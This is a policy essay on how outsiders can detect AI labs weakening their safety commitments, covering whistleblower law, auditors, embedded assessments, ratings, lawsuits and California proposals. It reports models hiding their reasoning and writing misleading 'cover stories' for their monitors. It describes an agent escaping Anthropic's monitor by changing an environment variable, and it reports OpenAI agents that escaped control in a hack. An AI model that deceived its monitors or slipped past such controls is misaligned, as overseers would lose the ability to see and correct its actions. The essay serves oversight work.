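| **"Covered" employee**, whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same, plus a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law |
| **Contractor** | Nothing, unless a court decides that the person is really an employee |
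| **Outside evaluator** | Nothing |

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to whoever filed a report and brief the board every quarter, so managers can't easily keep a complaint to themselves.

Critics object most to the people SB 53 leaves out. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments, although labs often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. It is also unclear who counts as "covered". LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

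According to LawAI, SB 53 lets employees sue for damages and ask a court to stop retaliation, and it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* therefore goes too far when it objects that the law lacks a proper set of remedies. The fine is a better target for criticism, because a company that retaliates faces a penalty of up to $10,000, whereas other violations of SB 53 can bring up to $1 million.

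These rules are much better suited to exposing a breach than hollowing. Suppose a framework says only that the lab will maintain "appropriate" testing staff, and the lab cuts the team from 40 people to 15. An employee who reported the cut would struggle to name a duty the lab had violated. A covered employee could instead report a danger, but only one that met the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, and few people could show that a smaller team had created such a danger. An employee who sees the lab break a purely voluntary promise has the same difficulty, unless the lab has also made a misleading statement that the law covers.

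The public may not hear about a qualifying report. The protected channels are for reporting to managers, the state's attorney general and other authorities, not to newspapers. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53. An outsider therefore can't treat the absence of known complaints as evidence that a lab is keeping its commitments.

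### What employees told Axios

People who want to inform the public still go to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, is based on conversations with more than two dozen sources. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the sources, some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want to stop training new models. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

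An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that meant making sacrifices. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

These accounts deserve attention as evidence of danger, but they are weaker evidence of drift. Staff at a lab that kept every commitment might also be frightened if its models had suddenly become much more capable. The sources mostly described the models and predicted what executives might do, and the story doesn't identify a commitment that either company had broken. Two dozen sources is a large number, but colleagues who attend the same meetings and read the same internal messages are not independent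 witnesses.

In the following week, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which also fits its reply better than the employees' fear. The employees may still have been right to worry, and their warnings may have contributed to the pause. An insider's account is much stronger evidence of drift when it includes a detail that outsiders can check against a baseline, such as the name of a skipped test or the date a manager waived a rule.

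### Who picks and pays the auditor

Outside assessors don't risk their careers in the same way, but they may depend on the company they assess. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

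Under the old arrangements, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

A clean audit can be weak evidence of compliance. Out of 100 plants under the old arrangements, 59 were over the limit but auditors reported only 7, so at least 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports were over it. Someone who knew the true overall rate would have lowered their estimate of a violation only from 59% to 56% after reading a plant's clean report.

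Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure than the quality of a safety test. So few organizations can assess an AI lab that random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. A central fund and a second team that repeats some of the work would be more practical. The basic lesson probably applies to AI labs too, since an assessor who wants to be hired again has the same motive to please the client in either industry.

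### METR's reports and embedded assessments

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, so they can't see how the lab uses and supervises it. In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators have access similar to an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in the lab's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) describes the first two such assessments of AI labs, both involving METR. The paper also describes METR's wider *Frontier Risk Report*, which includes findings from the first assessment.

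| | Anthropic (March 2026) | OpenAI (July–August 2026) | *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic | The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident | Capabilities, internal use and monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| **Access** | One METR employee on site for three weeks | METR and Redwood Research on site for six days, without being able to query the model or reach infrastructure data directly | Nonpublic information, including answers to METR's detailed questionnaire |
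| **Publication** | METR published a report, with sensitive details removed | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | METR did not need the labs' approval to publish |
| **What readers learn about redactions** | | How much they matter to the findings | Some context is missing, but METR did not mark every omission |

At Anthropic, METR's employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. One was that the monitoring covered only activity that the system labeled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could escape the monitor by changing a single environment variable, a setting that affected how its activity was labeled. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Before then, Anthropic could have written in good faith that it monitored its internal agents, and no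 reader could have found the gap.

The OpenAI assessment was more constrained. The assessors planned two days on site and returned for more after finding limitations in early drafts of their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's broad right to redact also means readers must trust the assessors' judgment of how much the missing material matters.

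An assessor can nevertheless make redactions less of an obstacle. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers wherever nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions. If a redacted passage contains the reason for loosening a commitment, a reader who can't see it would normally have to leave the case undecided, but an assessor who has read it can say whether it supports the change.

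Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to giving outside assessors ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Under his proposed terms, Anthropic could remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to its security, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Altman has also promised that OpenAI will give independent evaluators employee-like access. A reviewer should save both promises as baselines.

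The exception for "commercially sensitive" information could turn out to be large, since a lab might apply it to staffing and compute, the figures that would reveal hollowing. Anthropic has made it harder for itself to withhold compute figures on those grounds, because it published its own breakdown and wrote that it plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor such measurements.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessors would have the final say over the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The paper's priorities are how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models behave as intended. These are sensible priorities for reducing danger, but they do not directly include the number of safety staff or the time allowed for tests. An assessor looking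 for drift should ask for both, and for the same measurements each quarter.

Continuous access would also solve a selection problem. A lab that decides whether and when to invite assessors may invite them mainly when it expects good results. But assessors and lab staff who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticize one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and making them wait before they take a job with a lab. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

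Another term to look for is an *exit clause*, which would let a lab block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause might persuade more labs to take part, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. If readers know that the clause exists, unpublished findings are a bad sign, because a lab with a good result would have little reason to block publication.

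Assessors also need to know what they may do if a lab ignores them. METR's public report on the Anthropic assessment describes no formal procedure for that situation, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that a nondisclosure agreement can bar an evaluator from taking a concern to the lab's board, a regulator or the public, even if the danger is imminent. Legislators cut protection for evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute. Until the law changes, that protection has to come from the contract with the lab, so readers should check whether the assessors have published the contract's terms.

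### Audit laws and weak standards

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer has complied with the part of the Act that contains the framework duties. The lab hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Requiring independence rules out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the auditor still wants to keep the client.

California has approached the problem by regulating the assessors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither description mentions a duty for labs to submit to an assessment,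 and the governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new recommendation.

One objection to all such audits is that a lab can pass by meeting a weak standard. A lab that has promised only that it "may" consult experts will pass every year, whether or not it consults them. Gujarat's auditors had a numerical limit to check, but the frameworks that states can enforce are vague in places, and a clean audit could make them look more demanding than they are.

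Auditors can report more than a verdict, although the objection is right about the verdict itself. An auditor could, for instance, read board minutes to check whether OpenAI had presented updates of its governance framework to the board as promised. An auditor also has to decide what a vague term means before checking compliance with it. If the published report says that the auditor took "appropriate" testing staff to mean 40 people in 2028 and 15 in 2029, readers can see that the term was reinterpreted and the commitment hollowed out, even if the lab passes both times. Auditors should therefore publish what they measured and how they interpreted each commitment, as well as whether the lab complied.

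The standard would still be as weak as before. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards, and that labs should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would answer the objection more fully if the state chose good standards and kept them up to date, which is difficult when measurement methods change every few months.

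Audits could also give labs a reason to promise less, because a detailed framework contains more commitments that an auditor might find broken. Some labs may weaken their frameworks before the first Illinois audits in 2028. But they would have to publish the new version, so anyone who saved the old one could see what was weakened.

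## Who reads AI lab disclosures and can act on them

An outsider who finds a weakened commitment or a missing test can change something at the lab only if the finding reaches someone whose decision the lab cares about, before that person decides. In other industries, disclosure worked best when it was built into decisions people already had to make. Most people who could use AI labs' documents either lack the expertise to understand them or have no decision to use them in.

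### Seven groups of users

| User | What they can understand | Decision the information could enter | When they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumers** | A grade or a headline | Which chatbot to use or pay for | At sign-up and renewal |
| **Business customers** | Contract terms and changelogs, and system cards if they employ specialists | Which model to build on, and on what terms | At purchase, renewal or a change of model |
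| **Investors** | Financial filings and legal risks | Whether to buy or sell, and at what price | At a funding round or share sale, then continuously once shares trade |
| **Insurers** | Incident records and answers to their own questions | Whether to cover a lab, and for how much | Usually once a year |
| **Employees** | Nearly everything in their own area | Whether to join, stay, object or report | At any time, but especially before a release |
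| **Regulators** | Most of it, if they hire specialists | Whether to investigate, sue or fine | Usually after an incident or complaint |
| **Legislators** | Summaries, testimony and striking cases | Whether to change the law | During the legislative session |

Consumers have the least reason to read AI lab disclosures, because a subscriber who leaves a careless lab is no safer from an attack carried out with that lab's model. By contrast, a diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade is less likely to get food poisoning.

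Business customers have more at stake, because an unannounced change to a model can break their own products. Companies that use a general model name receive each new version automatically, while those that use a dated version must choose when to switch and can read the new system card first.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public creates a new way for safety news to reach investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded testimony from the company's executives on October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic pitched its shares. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

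But investors may also reward drift. According to Gallagher's summary, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that the investors and compute providers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. If they are right, an investor who learns that a lab has dropped a promise to pause might buy more shares. Disclosure to investors would then restrain a lab only where drift is likely to cost it money, for example through lawsuits or lost contracts.

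Employees understand the documents best, but most of the ways they can act on them are risky. Deciding whether to accept a job is an exception. A researcher with offers from several labs can ask how many people test each model, and for how long, while each lab is still trying to hire them.

Regulators can compel labs to answer questions, but they first need a reason to ask. SB 53 gives them no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

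SB 53 gives legislators a larger role than its earlier drafts did. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, those drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's key definitions. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can recommend updates, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new California laws usually take effect the following January. Faster action requires a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. If evidence of drift appears in February, a new law responding to it may therefore not take effect until the next year.

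### Watchdogs and ratings

Since few of these people will read a safety framework, they depend on intermediaries. Three of the best known use very different methods.

| | Watchtower | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publisher** | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Researchers at Stanford and other universities |
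| **Method** | Analyses of individual changes and alleged violations | Letter grades from outside reviewers | Points for information disclosed, out of 100 |
| **Drift it can show** | Rewriting, reinterpretation and breach | Mainly rewriting, in the reviewers' comments | A company becoming more secretive |
| **Main weakness** | The group chooses its own cases | Silence and bad practice can earn the same grade | A company can score well by disclosing poor practices |

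Watchtower is the most useful of the three for detecting drift, because each entry concerns a particular commitment. In the cases Gallagher describes, the Midas Project compared a release with the company's framework, and in Google's case it also questioned the company. Readers can look up the same passages and disagree. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and it has no power to demand documents. A company with few entries may have kept its promises, made very few promises, or escaped attention.

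Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

None of the three companies that failed had answered the institute's survey. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, so a company that did good work in private could have received a low grade. Changes in rank, such as xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, are also hard to interpret, because a company can lose places when its rivals improve. The reviewers' comments are better evidence of drift than the grades. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger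 thresholds. Readers can check this claim against the old texts.

Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, even though customers can then add the safety controls they need. This objection is fair for controls that customers are better placed to choose, but weaker for testing before release, because a developer can't recall weights that others have copied. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about that risk might have graded the same conduct higher.

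The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose, not how safe they are. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who started it in 2023, check whether a developer discloses each of 100 items, such as the computing power used in training. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the items and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop that year does not show that the same companies became more secretive. To measure a trend, a reader would have to compare the same companies on the unchanged items.

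### Did scrutiny change what labs did?

A rating body has an interest in saying that companies listen to it. Its claim is more credible if a lab made a visible change soon after the body criticized it, the change addressed that criticism, and the lab had no other obvious reason to make it.

The 2024 edition of the transparency index meets this standard. Its researchers asked developers to report on each item, and the developers disclosed new information on about 17 items on average. They had little other reason to publish those facts then. The new disclosures don't show that any model became safer.

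Journalists probably led OpenAI to change its restrictive exit agreements, since the company said it was changing them after the press exposed them in May 2024. Reports about its agents' posts on a German wiki probably also led OpenAI to promise standards for disclosing misalignment. But OpenAI was under pressure from several investigations by then, so the reports may have affected the timing of the promise more than the decision to make it.

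It is harder to tell whether The Midas Project's questions about new evaluations prompted Google's late card for the Deep Think upgrade, because Google may already have planned to publish the card with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first. Participation did rise, with five of nine companies responding. The effect on internal discussions is only a claim, and the reviewers' findings count against a large effect, because the four companies they said had weakened their pause commitments include the three with the best grades.

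### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face incident faster than legislators could. On August 3, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, 15 of them wrote to the company's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so safely.

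The attorneys general drew on OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's technical report and press stories. Some of the 11 categories quote OpenAI's post, which shows how a specific disclosure can help officials ask for more. None of the signatories came from California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, and the letter mentions consumer protection and privacy laws instead.

The FTC followed in October, sending Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each that covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators can use the marketing materials to detect drift by comparing what a company told customers with its internal records. These are demands for evidence and do not mean the FTC has found a violation. The same month, a federal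 task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix the problems.

California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on November 16.

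California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards.

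The court has not yet tested the allegations, and one passage conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. But in its August account, OpenAI said its own security alert came the day before it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, the public knew about a third of the incidents at most. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but an outsider judging OpenAI's containment by the public count would have been badly misled. Only an official with the power to investigate obtained the larger number, and even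 then, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

### Why not SB 53?

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The front page of the complaint instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law. One likely reason is that state emergency officials had already said the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

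The maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be another reason. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue. Suppose finishing a promised test would delay a release by a week and reduce that week's revenue by 1%. The delay would cost almost $4 million, so a company concerned only with money would skip the test and pay the fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million at the same revenue.

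The Unfair Competition Law sets an even smaller penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI's two companies would together owe $400,000. If it counted each misled customer instead, 100,000 customers would bring their combined total to $500 million. Bonta is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users.

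These cases suggest that a vague framework does not fully protect a lab, because officials can also hold the lab to what it tells customers. This is another reason to save what labs publish outside their frameworks, including marketing pages.

### California's November proposals

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws. A state agency had developed the recommendations with four outside experts. They would give officials several new decisions to make, so information from the labs would become much more useful.

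| Recommendation | Difference from SB 53 | Likely effect on detecting drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline standards set by the state** | Labs now choose their own standards | A lab could no longer rewrite the minimum it has to meet |
| **Independent testing** during training, development and deployment | Labs run their own tests and decide when to involve outsiders | Outsiders could detect skipped tests before a release |
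| **Wider incident reporting** | SB 53 covers few incidents without actual harm | Officials might see near misses and trends |
| **Emergency shutdown orders**, with verified plans for carrying them out | No such power | Labs would have to show that they can stop a model |
| **Power to cap recursive self-improvement**, in which AI designs its own successors | No such power | Officials would need regular figures on how much research AI performs |

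All of this still needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Newsom's position has changed considerably. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Lawfare, he argued that the bill would restrict every use of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of technological change. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to reconsider, but his concern about pace still applies. A testing standard that legislators debate in spring and bring into force the following January may describe models that labs no longer use.

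The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, published a week before Newsom's recommendations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can lock in bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They identify three early choices that will affect how well it works: which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

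Detail matters most for detecting drift, because a vague framework gives officials little to compare with the lab's conduct. Officials could ask for a named decision-maker and a deadline for each important commitment without choosing the technical standard themselves. Sorting incidents well also matters, because an official who reads each report separately could miss that the same safeguard has failed five times.

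Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity for outside assessment, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Readers should know this, but it does not make the advice wrong, and asking for more incident information hardly favors the labs.

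### The case against stricter mandates

The Constitution may limit what a state can make labs disclose. xAI has challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The case is on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, thinks the outcome could affect transparency rules across the country. The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets labs redact what they publish, but the compelled-speech argument could still apply to a rule that makes a lab describe its own safety failures.

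Federal policy is another obstacle. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. A Justice Department task force is also targeting California's laws, according to Moses. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a broader AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support had not passed Congress by mid-November.

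The strongest objection is that officials may choose bad standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, but points to financial accounting as an alternative. A private expert board writes the accounting rules for American companies under SEC oversight. Gillian Hadfield, who advised on Newsom's recommendations, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

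This would let standards change faster than legislation can. But if labs could choose which body to work with, the bodies might compete by being lenient, which is the problem Gujarat's auditors had.

Not all labs oppose stronger rules. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". A reviewer can record that statement too and later compare it with the company's position on particular bills.

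### Three places to put disclosure

A government that doesn't want to set technical standards can still make sure that someone reads a lab's documents before making a decision the lab cares about, such as whether to buy its products, insure it or approve a release.

Procurement would be the easiest place to start, because an agency can put disclosure conditions in a contract. At each renewal, it could require the lab to supply a marked-up copy of its safety framework showing any changes, the dates on which it finished testing each model, and a list of commitments it had missed. A hypothetical $50 million contract would be worth fifty times SB 53's maximum fine, and the agency could decline to renew it without proving a violation. But an agency that has built its systems around one model may renew regardless of what the lab discloses. This is only a proposal, and none of the three state frontier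 AI laws requires it.

**Insurers** would charge more to cover a lab that had drifted from its safety commitments. In an invented example, an insurer thinks a lab that keeps its commitments has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million claim, and a lab that has drifted has a 2% chance. Before expenses, the fair annual premiums would be $2 million and $4 million. The insurer could ask for confidential records, and a lab that lied might lose its coverage. But insurers have little past data for estimating these chances, and the worst disasters could be too large for them to cover.

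Requiring labs to carry such insurance is also only a proposal, but California has passed a law that could help. As Moses explains, SB 813 makes a voluntary audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues it over harm from AI. That gives insurers a reason to charge audited labs less.

**Release approval** would have the greatest effect, because a lab could not sell a model until an official had read the evidence. It would work like the bank merger reviews that helped make lending reports effective, but it is also only a proposal for AI models. The independent testing before deployment that California's recommendation calls for would have nearly the same effect if a failed test blocked the release.

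OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is a partial precedent. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could have opposed the plan, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to make concessions when it negotiated with him. Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But the review was a single event, and a year later Bonta was suing the company over safety.

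Requiring officials to approve each release would give them that influence repeatedly. But it would be slow, and an agency without enough specialists might delay harmless models or approve whatever it received. It also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved and was still testing it. A rule that covered such cases would require a lab to get approval before giving a dangerous model access to tools or networks, even inside the company.
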